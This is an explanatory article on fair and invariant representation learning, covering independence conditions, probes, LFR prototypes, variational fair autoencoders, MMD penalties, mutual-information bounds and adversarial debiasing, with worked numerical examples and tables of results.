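# Fair and invariant representation learning, and how it led to concept erasure

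## What it means for a representation to hide an attribute

Fair and invariant representation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that re-encode data to keep what is useful for prediction and remove a chosen property, such as a person's sex or race, or the hospital a scan came from. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) traces the fairness branch to a 2013 paper by Richard Zemel and colleagues. The same idea is now used in medical imaging, in models that must work on data from new sources, and in language models, where it is called concept erasure.

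An encoder is a function, nowadays usually a neural network, that turns an input X, such as a row of census data or a chest X-ray, into a vector of numbers called the representation Z. Someone then trains a predictor on Z to produce Ŷ, a guess at an outcome Y such as whether the patient has fluid in the lungs. The sensitive attribute S is the property that Z should hide. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) write the process as a chain, X → Z → Ŷ. Much of the theory follows from the predictor receiving information about the person only through Z. Some encoders also take S as an input, so they can shift one group's data onto the other's.

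People want to hide S for three reasons, one of which is to make decisions fair. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) separates a trusted data owner from a vendor who classifies people. In its example, taken from a 2010 newspaper report, an advertising network tracked visitors' browsing and shopping and sorted each visitor into one of 66 market segments, which a credit-card company used to choose which card to offer. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) keeps the separation between owner and vendor and describes two kinds of vendor the owner should worry about. An indifferent vendor wants accuracy and does not care how it is achieved, while an adversarial vendor sets out to discriminate. If Z contains no information about S, the owner does not need to find out which kind of vendor will use it.

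Another reason is privacy. A customer may not want an insurer to work out her ethnicity from Z, even if the insurer never acts on it. Differential privacy does not prevent this. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) points out that it stops an attacker from learning whether a given person was in the dataset, but the attacker can still infer attributes from correlations in the population.

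The last reason is robustness. Here S is the source of the data, such as a hospital, a camera or a year, which the literature calls an environment. A model that relies on the quirks of one hospital's scanner may fail at the next hospital, and an encoder that hides which hospital the data came from should remove those quirks. Madras and colleagues note that this problem is closely related to fairness. In both problems, one representation has to serve several distributions.

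### Deleting the column

The simplest remedy is to delete the column S before training. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, and it fails whenever the remaining columns predict S. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives two examples: a name on a résumé can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history can reveal it through a combination of clues.

US law bars lenders from using race as an input to consumer lending models, and many firms choose not to ask for it, so an analyst who wants to enforce fairness by race first has to predict race. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) describes a popular method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which predicts race from surname and location. A lending model trained on surname and location can use the same information about race, even if nobody intends it to.

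An attribute can't be removed from an image by deleting a column, as it can from a table. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary models to detect fluid in the lungs and enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, without giving them the patient's sex. New classifiers trained on the models' representations then recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.98. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other; 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.) Parikh and colleagues stress that a representation can contain only task-relevant features and still reveal the group, because those features are more common in one group than in the other. Recovering sex from a representation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses sex improperly.

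In an invented example, two equally large groups, A and B, take a professional exam. The base rates, or shares of each group that pass, are 60% in A and 30% in B. The data contain only one feature, the mock exam result X, and no column for group membership S. In both groups, X is 1 for 80% of the people who go on to pass and 20% of those who go on to fail. The encoder changes nothing, so the representation Z equals X.

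| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 (base rate) | 60% | 30% |
| X = 1 among those with Y = 1 | 80% | 80% |
| X = 1 among those with Y = 0 | 20% | 20% |
| X = 1 in the whole group | 56% | 38% |
| Y = 1 among those with X = 1 | 86% | 63% |
| Y = 1 among those with X = 0 | 27% | 10% |

The share of group A with X = 1 is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%, and the share of group B is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%. In group A, 48% of people both have X = 1 and pass, so the pass rate among those with X = 1 is 0.48/0.56 = 86%. In group B it is 0.24/0.38 = 63%. Base rates this unequal do occur in real data. In Adult, a 1994 US census dataset that much of this field uses to test its methods, Zhao and Gordon count 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women with incomes of at least $50,000.

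### Three independence conditions

"Z hides S" can mean several things, and the differences matter a good deal.

**Marginal invariance**, the plain reading of hiding an attribute, means that Z has the same distribution in every group. In symbols, P(Z | S = A) = P(Z | S = B), or Z ⊥ S, where ⊥ stands for "is independent of". Equivalently, the mutual information I(Z;S), the number of bits Z reveals about S, is zero. In the example, X is 1 for 56% of one group and 38% of the other, so the condition fails, though not by much, since I(X;S) is about 0.024 bits out of the one bit needed to identify the group.

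Marginal invariance matters for fairness because it implies demographic parity, the criterion that positive predictions be equally frequent in all groups. Parikh and colleagues prove this by noting that if Z has the same distribution across groups, then so do any predictions computed from Z alone, which means the predictor accepts the same share of each group. Demographic parity does not imply marginal invariance, because a predictor that accepts everyone satisfies parity on any representation.

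A firm can satisfy parity in bad faith. Dwork and colleagues list ways to do this, including deliberately choosing the "wrong" members of a protected group. In the example, a firm could hire everyone with X = 1 from group A and fill a 56% quota from group B by lottery. The hiring rates are equal, but 86% of the hires from A will pass the exam, compared with 30% of those from B, and the firm can then point to the difference. Chouldechova and Roth object more broadly that statistical criteria of this kind protect the average member of a group but guarantee nothing to any particular person.

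**Class-conditional invariance** requires Z to have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome: P(Z | Y = y, S = A) = P(Z | Y = y, S = B) for each value y, or Z ⊥ S given Y. The example satisfies this exactly, since X is 1 for 80% of positives and 20% of negatives in both groups. Class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds, which requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups, because any predictor computed from Z inherits the invariance within each outcome. Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that requires only equal true-positive rates. A predictor that outputs X has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups, but its acceptance rate is 18 percentage points higher for group A. This gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates: X is 1 more often for positives than for negatives by 0.8 −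 0.2 = 0.6, the base rates differ by 0.3, and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If both groups had the same base rate, the same feature would be marginally invariant, so whether Z hides S depends on the population as well as the encoder.

**Invariant prediction** reverses the conditioning. It requires Y to have the same distribution in every group for a given value of Z: P(Y | Z, S) = P(Y | Z), or Y ⊥ S given Z. This fails here, because a pass in the mock exam means an 86% chance of a positive outcome in group A and a 63% chance in group B. Ignoring the groups gives an estimate of 77% for everyone with X = 1, which is 9 points too low for A and 13 too high for B. The matching fairness criterion is sufficiency, which requires that people with the same score have the same chance of a positive outcome whatever their group. Calibration by group also requires the score to equal that chance. When Z satisfies invariant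 prediction, the best probability estimate computed from Z is calibrated in every group.

Invariant prediction is the condition that matters for robustness, because it means that a rule learned in one hospital still holds in the next. But it doesn't require the representation Z to hide S. If Z includes S itself, so that Z = (X, S), the condition holds trivially, because nothing about S is left to learn once Z is known. Predictors built on Z also don't always inherit the condition. For example, a predictor that gives everyone the same score satisfies sufficiency, which is the same condition applied to scores, only if the base rates are equal across groups.

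All three conditions can hold together. Balunović and colleagues construct an example with two groups of points in the plane, one above the horizontal axis and one below it. The label depends on whether a point's two coordinates have the same sign, and both groups have a base rate of one half. If an encoder reverses the signs of both coordinates for one group, the two groups coincide, and the first coordinate of Z predicts the label almost perfectly in both. When the base rates differ and the label is binary, no representation meets even two of the conditions, except in degenerate cases such as a constant Z or one that predicts the label perfectly.

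### From the representation to every predictor built on it

The case for working on Z instead of on one model's decisions rests on the data-processing inequality, under which no computation on Z, random or deterministic, can add information about S. For a prediction Ŷ computed from Z, this means I(Ŷ;S) ≤ I(Z;S). Zhao and Gordon use a version for distances between distributions, in which putting two distributions through the same processing cannot move them further apart by any f-divergence, a broad class of measures. Dwork and colleagues note that their fairness guarantee likewise survives any later processing. The inequality applies when the later computation has access to S only through Z, so it doesn't cover a vendor who can match Z to a file of surnames.

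Total variation is the most useful of these distances here. It is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to any event. For a finite set of values, it is half the sum of the absolute differences, which in the example is ½(|0.56 − 0.38| + |0.44 − 0.62|) = 0.18. Suppose the encoder flips X at random one time in four before releasing it as Z. Z is then 1 for 53% of group A and 44% of group B, and the distance falls to 0.09. The flips also raise the error of using Z as the prediction of Y from 20% to 35%. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when base rates differ.

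Total variation distance caps the demographic parity gap, the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, for every predictor built on Z. Madras and colleagues prove this with an argument that adversarial training depends on. An attacker guesses S from Z, and his score is the share of group A he identifies correctly plus the share of group B he identifies correctly, minus 1. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect guessing scores 1. The attacker can use any yes-or-no predictor by guessing "A", the group it accepts more often, whenever it accepts and "B" whenever it rejects. His score is then P(Ŷ = 1 | A) + P(Ŷ = 0 | B) − 1, which equals the predictor's parity gap. The best possible attacker scores at least as much, and his score is the total variation distance. An encoder that keeps the best attacker's score low therefore keeps the parity gap low for every predictor, even those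 built without regard to fairness.

In the example, guessing "A" when X = 1 scores 0.56 + 0.62 − 1 = 0.18, and no predictor can have a larger gap. A predictor that accepts a fraction p of the people with X = 1 and a fraction q of the rest has a gap of 0.18 × |p − q|. Madras and colleagues prove a similar bound for equalized odds. The differences in false-positive and false-negative rates add up to no more than the sum of two total variation distances, one within each outcome, and both distances are zero in the example.

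The total variation also determines how accurately an attacker can guess the group from Z. Balunović and colleagues show that the best attacker guesses, for each value of Z, the group in which that value is more likely, and that this attacker's accuracy is (1 + total variation)/2 when the groups are equally large. In the example, that is 59%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A single feature that lets an attacker guess the group with 59% accuracy is more or less harmless, but several such features together leak more. With 25 features as weak as this one, independent within each group, the attacker would be right about 82% of the time, and with a hundred about 97% (using a normal approximation). Comparing accuracy with 50% is also misleading when the groups differ in size. In Zhao and Gordon's version of Adult, 67.3% of the people are men, so anyone who always answers "male" is right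 67% of the time without learning anything from Z. For such data, the average of the two groups' accuracies or the AUROC is a better measure.

### Probes, and how little a failed one proves

Computing total variation requires the distribution of Z in each group, which is unknown when Z is a long vector from an ordinary neural network. Balunović and colleagues use an invertible encoder whose output densities they can calculate if they know the input densities. Most other researchers estimate leakage with a probe, a new classifier trained to predict S from Z. They freeze the encoder, compute Z for people whose S is known, train the probe on some of these people, and test it on the rest.

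Parikh and colleagues trained five probes on each representation (a logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three small neural networks) and reported the most successful one. For Adult, they first removed half the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate. The best probe then reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the representation from ordinary training and 0.58 on the one from an encoder built for marginal invariance. On the chest X-rays, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to between 0.62 and 0.64. They therefore call the result approximate invariance.

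A probe is itself an attacker, so a successful one shows that the representation leaks the attribute. If its accuracy averages 59% over the two groups, the total variation distance between them is at least 2 × 0.59 − 1 = 0.18, up to sampling error. But a probe's failure gives no upper bound on the distance. Suppose Z consists of two random bits that are equal for everyone in group A and different for everyone in group B. Each bit on its own is a fair coin flip in both groups, so logistic regression on the pair ends up with weights of zero and 50% accuracy. Yet a decision tree that checks one bit and then the other identifies everyone's group, so the true distance is 1, the largest possible.

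Small samples also make a leak harder to detect. With 100 test cases, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 5 points, so even the real leak in the exam example would be hard to tell from chance.

Madras and colleagues warn that a data owner who uses too weak an adversary will underestimate the unfairness a hostile vendor can achieve. Chouldechova and Roth see the same difficulty for auditors and regulators who would have to certify a representation as fair. One response is to look for the strongest adversary. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) defines the optimal adversary as the predictor with the largest demographic parity gap. It proves that when S and Ŷ are both binary, this gap corresponds to the absolute covariance between them (four times the absolute covariance if the groups are equally large). The worst-case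 predictor can then be found by searching for the best predictor of S. In practice, the method trains this predictor by gradient descent and gets one that is only approximately optimal, so the reliability of its fairness test depends on how close the approximation is.

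## Encoders that match the distributions of the groups

The earliest fair encoders compare the groups' distributions directly and penalise the difference. They grew out of a proposal by Dwork and colleagues for fairness between individuals, which requires that similar people get similar treatment. A classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes, and a metric d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the task at hand. The rule is a Lipschitz condition, D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people, where D is a distance between distributions such as total variation. With total variation, the chances of acceptance for two applicants at distance 0.1 can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Treating everyone identically always satisfies the rule, so the vendor using the classifier also supplies a loss function, and a linear program finds the mapping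 with the lowest expected loss that meets the condition.

Whether individual fairness also brings demographic parity depends on how far apart the metric places the groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that, when D is total variation and no distance exceeds 1, the largest parity gap an individually fair mapping can have equals the Earthmover distance between the groups. This distance is the smallest total of probability moved times distance needed to turn one group's distribution into the other's. In the exam example, turning group A's distribution into group B's means moving 18 points of probability from X = 1 to X = 0. The gap can therefore reach 9 points if the metric places people with different mock results at distance 0.5, and 18 points if it places them at distance 1. Individual fairness thus permits any dependence on S that comes from differences the metric counts as relevant.

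For groups that lie too far apart, Dwork and colleagues propose a further step that maps each member of the protected group to a distribution over members of the other group. The protected group as a whole then reproduces the other group's distribution, at the lowest possible average distance. In the exam example, everyone in B with X = 1 keeps that value, and a random 29% of those with X = 0 are changed to 1. Z is then 1 for 56% of each group, so it satisfies marginal invariance.

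Dwork and colleagues' framework needs a metric, and they admit that justifying one is among its hardest parts. The mapping also covers only a given set of individuals, with no rule for new applicants.

### Learned prototypes

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, tackle both problems by learning the encoder, and part of the metric, from data. Their method, LFR, places K prototypes v₁, …, v_K in the same space as the inputs and describes each person by closeness to each prototype:

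M_k(x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

These shares add up to 1, and the nearest prototype gets the largest share. The distance is a weighted sum of squared differences, Σ_i α_i (x_i − v_ki)². Each group has its own learned weights α, so a feature can count for more in one group than in the other. On the Adult dataset, the weight for "never married" differed most between women and men.

Training minimises a sum of three terms, L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y:

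- L_z, for parity, adds up over the prototypes the absolute difference between the two groups' average shares.
- L_x, for reconstruction, is the squared error of rebuilding each input as the weighted average of prototypes, Σ_k M_k(x) v_k.
- L_y, for prediction, is the cross-entropy of the guess ŷ = Σ_k M_k(x) w_k, where w_k is a learned probability of a positive outcome for prototype k.

The prediction is linear in the shares, so if both groups have the same average shares, they get the same average prediction. Zemel and colleagues fixed A_x at 0.01 and searched over values up to 10 for A_y and A_z. The fairness toolkit AIF360 weights parity far more heavily by default, with A_z = 50 and A_y = 1.

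Zemel and colleagues tested LFR on three datasets. Adult has 45,222 people, with sex as the sensitive attribute. German has 1,000 bank customers with good or bad credit, with age as the sensitive attribute. Health has 147,473 patients, and the task is to predict whether a patient will spend any days in hospital in a given year without revealing whether the patient is over 65. They compared LFR with logistic regression, with and without a fairness penalty, and with a naive Bayes classifier trained on altered labels. LFR made the gap between the groups' predictions very small on all three datasets while remaining fairly accurate. Naive Bayes did well on Adult but much worse on the larger Health data. LFR also gave near neighbours more similar predictions than the other methods did.

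The paper reports most of these results only as bar charts, but gives numbers for two. On Adult, the largest difference between men's and women's average use of any prototype was 0.0027. To test whether the shares could be reused for another prediction task, Zemel and colleagues removed age from the inputs, trained LFR with income as the outcome, and predicted age from the shares. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than when predicting age from the raw inputs, and the parity gap was more than 97% smaller.

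### Why equal averages are not enough

Zemel and colleagues conclude from the 0.0027 that Z and S have very little mutual information. That conclusion holds if Z is a single prototype drawn at random with probabilities M_k(x). But their predictors, including the one in the reuse test, received the whole list of shares, and two groups can have the same average shares but quite different distributions.

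The exam example shows how bad this can get. If one prototype is at 0.5 and another is at −0.5, a person with X = 0 is equally far from both and has a 50% share in each. If the weight α is 0.61 for group A and 1.10 for group B, a person with X = 1 has a 77% share in the first prototype in group A and a 90% share in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the first prototype if X = 1 | 77% | 90% |
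| Share in the first prototype if X = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Average share | 65% | 65% |

The averages agree, so L_z is zero and the encoder meets its parity condition exactly, but its output leaks more about group membership than X does. Anyone with a share of 77% must be in group A, and anyone with a share of 90% must be in group B. The total variation distance between the groups rises from 0.18 for X to 0.56, and the best attacker's accuracy rises from 59% to 78%. A vendor who accepts everyone with a share above 85% takes 38% of group B and nobody from group A.

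Zemel and colleagues did probe their representations for S, and accuracy moved much closer to 50%, but their probe was also linear in the shares. When the average shares are equal, such a probe makes the same average prediction for both groups, and it can't beat a constant guess on their accuracy measure as long as its predictions stay between 0 and 1. Like the loss, the test therefore misses any difference between the groups that leaves their average shares equal.

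Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, describe a leak of this kind, in which one group's shares are always 0 or 1 and the other's lie in between. They also found leakage in practice on the Adult dataset, where a random forest could recover S from LFR's representation even though LFR had the highest accuracy and the smallest parity gap of the methods they compared.

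### Giving the decoder the attribute

Louizos and colleagues build on the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an input into the mean and variance of a normal distribution, from which it draws Z, and the decoder reconstructs the input from Z. In their version, the Variational Fair Autoencoder (VFAE), both networks also receive S. Without outcome labels, training maximises

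E[log p(x | z, s)] − KL(q(z | x, s) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution, p(x | z, s) is the decoder's, and p(z) is a standard normal distribution, the same for every group. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution is from the second. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes any information Z carries about the input. The decoder already receives S, so storing it in Z increases the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

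This gives an incentive to leave S out, but no guarantee. It can also go too far: if S and Y are correlated, the encoder may discard much of what predicts Y. Louizos and colleagues therefore bring the outcome into training. Their fuller model treats Z as generated from Y and some remaining noise, and a classifier predicts Y from Z. The correlation between Y and S can then carry information about S back into Z, and a penalty has to remove it:

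VFAE objective = autoencoder bound with labels + α·E[log q(y | z)] − β·MMD²(Z in group A, Z in group B)

The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between two distributions' averages of any function in a certain class of smooth functions. In practice nobody has to search for that function, because a kernel k(z, z′), which scores the similarity of two points, gives the answer directly:

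MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance. In the exam example with Z = X and γ = 1, two people with the same mock result have similarity 1 and two people with different results have similarity 0.368. The average similarity is 0.6885 within group A, 0.7021 within group B and 0.6748 between them. MMD² is then 0.6885 + 0.7021 − 2 × 0.6748 = 0.041.

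The kernel determines which differences the penalty can miss. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) explains that with a "characteristic" kernel, such as the Gaussian, MMD is zero only for identical distributions, and that the linear kernel is not characteristic. With a linear kernel, MMD compares only averages, so it is exactly zero for the prototype shares above, as L_z is.

A Gaussian kernel does detect the leak in those shares, but with γ = 1 the MMD² is only 0.001, about a fortieth of the value for X, although the shares reveal far more about the group. This is because the shares differ by small amounts, and a wide kernel treats nearby points as nearly the same. With a narrower kernel (γ = 100), the MMD² is 0.41. A small MMD penalty therefore doesn't by itself mean a small leak. A common rule of thumb, the median heuristic, sets the kernel's width to the median distance between pairs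 of points (*Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling*, 2026).

Sampling adds noise to the penalty, which Louizos and colleagues computed on batches of 100 people, for representations with 30 or 50 dimensions. Their formula also includes each point's similarity to itself, which biases the estimate upwards. With 50 people from each group in the exam example, the estimate would average about 0.013 even if the groups had identical distributions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) reports that kernel tests become worse at detecting differences in high dimensions.

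On Adult, Louizos and colleagues judged VFAE the best of their methods at removing S while keeping most of the predictive information, and adding the MMD term reduced the parity gap considerably compared with the autoencoder alone. They list age as Adult's sensitive attribute, but their plot of the data is coloured by sex, as in Zemel and colleagues' setup. Accuracy on Health was not very informative, because only 15% of its patients went to hospital and every method seemed to predict that nobody would.

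The gains were clearer where S was only a nuisance. In photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, a random forest's accuracy at recognising the lighting fell from 95% on the raw images to 44% on Z, while its accuracy at recognising the person rose from 78% to 85%. Z still contained a good deal of information about the lighting, since random guessing among the five equally common directions would be right 20% of the time. On product reviews from four categories, a random forest guessed which of two categories a review came from with 53% to 56% accuracy, close to chance. VFAE also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than an adversarially trained network on 9 of 12 transfers between categories.

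### An upper bound on the leak

MMD is one of many possible distances, and Louizos and colleagues added it to an objective that has no direct connection with the mutual information I(Z;S). *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) instead penalises an upper bound on I(Z;S). Its encoder takes only X as input, so S is needed for training but not afterwards. The derivation takes four steps.

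1. The chain rule for mutual information gives I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X | S) + I(Z;S | X). The last term is zero, because the encoder computes Z from X alone and any randomness it adds is unrelated to S.
2. By definition, I(Z;X | S) = H(X | S) − H(X | Z,S), where the entropy H measures remaining uncertainty. Substituting, I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − H(X | S) + H(X | Z,S).
3. The true H(X | Z,S) is unknown, but no decoder can reconstruct X from Z and S with a lower average log loss than this entropy. Replacing the entropy by a trained decoder's loss can only raise the right-hand side.
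4. The result is I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) − H(X | S) − E[log p(x | z, s)].

H(X | S) depends only on the data, so it doesn't affect training. The remaining terms penalize any information Z carries about X and reward reconstructing X from Z and S. The easiest way to do well on both is to leave out of Z whatever S already supplies. Louizos and colleagues' autoencoder is trained with the same penalty and reward, which helps explain why it works.

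With Z = X in the exam example, I(Z;X) is 0.9974 bits, H(X | S) is 0.9738 bits, and reconstruction is perfect, so the bound is 0.0236 bits, which equals the true leak. A constant Z leaks nothing. With a decoder that uses S well, the loss is 0.9738 bits and the bound is correctly zero. A decoder that ignores S and predicts X = 1 with probability 47% for everyone has a loss of 0.9974 bits, which raises the bound to 0.0236 bits. A poor decoder can make the bound higher than the true leak, but it can't make it lower.

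I(Z;X) also needs an approximation, since it compares each person's distribution of Z with the average over everyone. Moyer and colleagues replace this comparison with the KL divergences between pairs of people in a batch, which have a closed form for normal distributions. On average, these are at least as large as the original quantity, so the penalty tends to remove too much information rather than too little. For real data, however, H(X | S) is unknown, so a data owner can lower the bound but can't tell from it how many bits still leak.

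Adversarial training errs in the opposite direction. It trains a second network to predict S from Z, and I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S | Z). An imperfect adversary has a loss above H(S | Z), which makes the leak look smaller than it is. Moyer and colleagues compared their method with VFAE and with an adversarial method by Xie and colleagues, training fresh probes on each finished representation. The results for Adult were:

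| | Probe's accuracy on sex | Accuracy on income |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the larger class | 67.5% | 75.2% |
| VFAE | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| Adversarial method of Xie and colleagues | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| Moyer and colleagues | 77.6% | 84.2% |

Their method leaked the least information about sex and lost no accuracy in predicting income, but a probe was still 10 percentage points more accurate than always guessing "male". On the German dataset, which they considered too small to distinguish the methods, their probe reached 69.8% accuracy, below the 72.5% from always guessing the larger class.

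The comparison deserves some caution because Moyer and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and could not reproduce the low leakage that Xie and colleagues had reported. In their runs, the adversary used in training predicted S badly, but a newly trained one predicted it easily. They acknowledge that their probe may have been stronger, and a revised version of their paper corrects a bug in the evaluation and a convergence failure in the adversarial baseline. They don't claim that adversarial training is always worse.

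The bound applies to the random draw Z but not to the mean of the distribution it is drawn from, which can reveal more about the group. Louizos and colleagues predicted from draws because the extra noise helped with invariance. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, tried both draws and means with a related autoencoder on photographs of celebrities. Training predictors on the means raised accuracy but produced very unfavourable parity gaps.

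*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* (2021) grants that Louizos's and Moyer's approaches don't depend on which predictor is used later, but criticizes them for trading off fairness and useful information inefficiently.

### Choosing the attribute afterwards

All the encoders so far require S to be chosen before training. A hospital that wants to hide age for one task and sex for another would need to train two encoders. Creager and colleagues instead put the information about each sensitive attribute in its own coordinate, which a user can delete later. This is a form of disentanglement, which tries to make each coordinate of a representation stand for one factor in the data.

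*On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) found that general-purpose representations can lead to unfair predictions even when S and Y are independent. More disentangled representations tended to give fairer predictions, even after accounting for accuracy, although this is a correlation across models.

Creager and colleagues split the representation into a general part z and sensitive coordinates b₁, b₂ and so on, one per attribute. Their model, FFVAE, maximises

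E[log p(x | z, b) + α·log p(s | b)] − γ·KL(q(z, b) ‖ q(z)·Π_j q(b_j)) − KL(q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b))

The term with α rewards each b_j for predicting its own attribute. The term with γ, called the total correlation, is zero when the sensitive coordinates are independent of one another and of z. The other two terms come from an ordinary autoencoder. The user can hide an attribute by deleting its coordinate or replacing it with noise, and can protect a combination such as older women by deleting several coordinates. The method requires the attributes themselves only during training.

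On synthetic images of shapes, where a shape's type correlated with its horizontal position, deleting the type coordinate almost eliminated the parity gap in predicting position, with very little loss of accuracy. The competing autoencoders reduced the gap by at most about 0.05. Fairness was harder to achieve on real photographs of celebrities, where the task was to predict heavy makeup while hiding combinations of being male, being chubby and wearing glasses. No model did well on every subgroup. FFVAE outperformed the competing model at every level of parity for some subgroups, but for people neither chubby nor wearing glasses, none of its solutions had a small gap.

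FFVAE can leave information about a sensitive attribute in the representation even after the user deletes that attribute's coordinate. This can happen in two ways. First, the penalty makes z independent of the coordinate b_j, not of the attribute itself, so if b_j predicts the attribute imperfectly, z can contain information about the attribute that b_j lacks. Second, the sensitive attributes may be correlated, in which case their coordinates can't be independent of each other if each predicts its own attribute perfectly. Creager and colleagues also tested FFVAE on 1,994 US neighbourhoods, where the share of Black residents and the share of residents who speak English poorly were among the sensitive attributes and were somewhat correlated. If the language coordinate is accurate, it still contains some information about race after the user deletes the race coordinate.

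## Encoders trained against an adversary

A penalty such as MMD relies on a kernel chosen in advance and catches only the differences that kernel can detect. Adversarial training replaces the fixed penalty with an adversary, a classifier trained alongside the encoder to predict S from Z. When the encoder removes one difference between the groups, the adversary can learn to use another. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) traces the idea to a 1991 report by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who used it to learn binary features independent of one another.

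### The game and one training step

The encoder turns X into Z, a predictor guesses Y from Z, and the adversary guesses S from Z. If L_Y is the predictor's average log loss and L_S is the adversary's, the three networks play a minimax game:

min over encoder and predictor, max over adversary, of L_Y − λ·L_S

The adversary maximises this expression by making L_S small, while the encoder is trained to make L_S large. The weight λ sets how much accuracy can be lost to hide S. Without L_Y, the encoder could defeat every adversary by outputting a constant Z, which would be useless for predicting Y.

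Training repeats the following step on one batch of examples after another:

1. The encoder computes Z for each example, and the other two networks make their guesses.
2. The predictor's weights move in the direction that lowers L_Y, and the adversary's weights move in the direction that lowers L_S.
3. The encoder's weights θ move in the direction that lowers L_Y and raises L_S: θ ← θ − μ(∂L_Y/∂θ − λ·∂L_S/∂θ), where μ is the step size.

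The minus sign before λ is awkward for standard software, which works backwards from the losses and adds the gradients that reach the encoder. Adding the adversary's gradient would train the encoder to make S easier to predict. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) solves this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary, which passes Z forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. An earlier version, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), multiplies it by −λ, so the adversary still learns at full speed when λ is small. In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues limit the effect of noisy signals early in training by raising λ gradually from 0 towards 1. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through.

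In their work S is the domain an example comes from. The source domain has labels and the target domain has none, so L_Y uses source examples only, while L_S uses both. In the main experiment, the source was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a plain background, and the target was MNIST-M, the same kind of digits blended into patches of colour photographs. A network trained only on the source read 52% of the target digits correctly. Domain-adversarial training raised this to 77%, a little over half of the way to the 96% that a network reached when trained on target labels. Ganin and colleagues ran three similar tests with street numbers and traffic signs:

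| Source → target | Source only | Adversarial | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic numbers → street numbers | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Street numbers → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic signs → real traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

In the opposite direction, from MNIST to street numbers, accuracy was about 25% with or without the adversary. On product reviews, average accuracy over twelve transfers between product categories rose only from 76.1% to 76.3%.

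### The same game for fairness and privacy

Edwards and Storkey took the idea from domain adaptation and replaced the domain with sex or race. They also added a decoder that reconstructs X from Z, so that Z could serve more than one task. The full loss is α·(reconstruction error) + γ·L_Y − β·L_S. They update the adversary's weights on one batch and all the other weights on the next.

They compared the method with Zemel and colleagues' prototypes on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and on Diabetes, about 100,000 US hospital records. The Diabetes task was to predict readmission while hiding whether the patient was white. For each method, they tried 100 random settings on each of five random splits of the data. For values of t from 0 to 3, they picked the setting with the best validation score, defined as accuracy − t × (parity gap). The adversarial method scored better on the test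 data at every t on both datasets. The advantage was statistically significant for most values of t on Adult and up to about t = 2 on Diabetes, but each comparison rests on only five pairs of results. The paper shows these comparisons only as plots. Raising β relative to γ reduced the parity gap up to a point, then made little difference.

Edwards and Storkey also removed text from photographs of faces. They overlaid text on half of the training images and trained an autoencoder against an adversary that judged whether an image contained text. The autoencoder never saw the same training photograph both with and without text, yet it produced plausible faces without text, though zooming in revealed flaws. A method based on prototypes would struggle with this task because it would have to rebuild each face as an average of template images.

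Hamm (2016), in *Minimax Filter*, uses the game for privacy. The filter is an encoder trained on public data, which a user then applies to her own pictures or recordings before releasing them. It minimises

−(loss of the best adversary) + ρ × (loss of the best honest analyst)

where the analyst either reconstructs the data or predicts something useful, such as a diagnosis. Hamm tested filters that kept facial expression, emotion in speech, or physical activity while hiding who the person was. He reports that they cut identification to near chance without much loss of usefulness.

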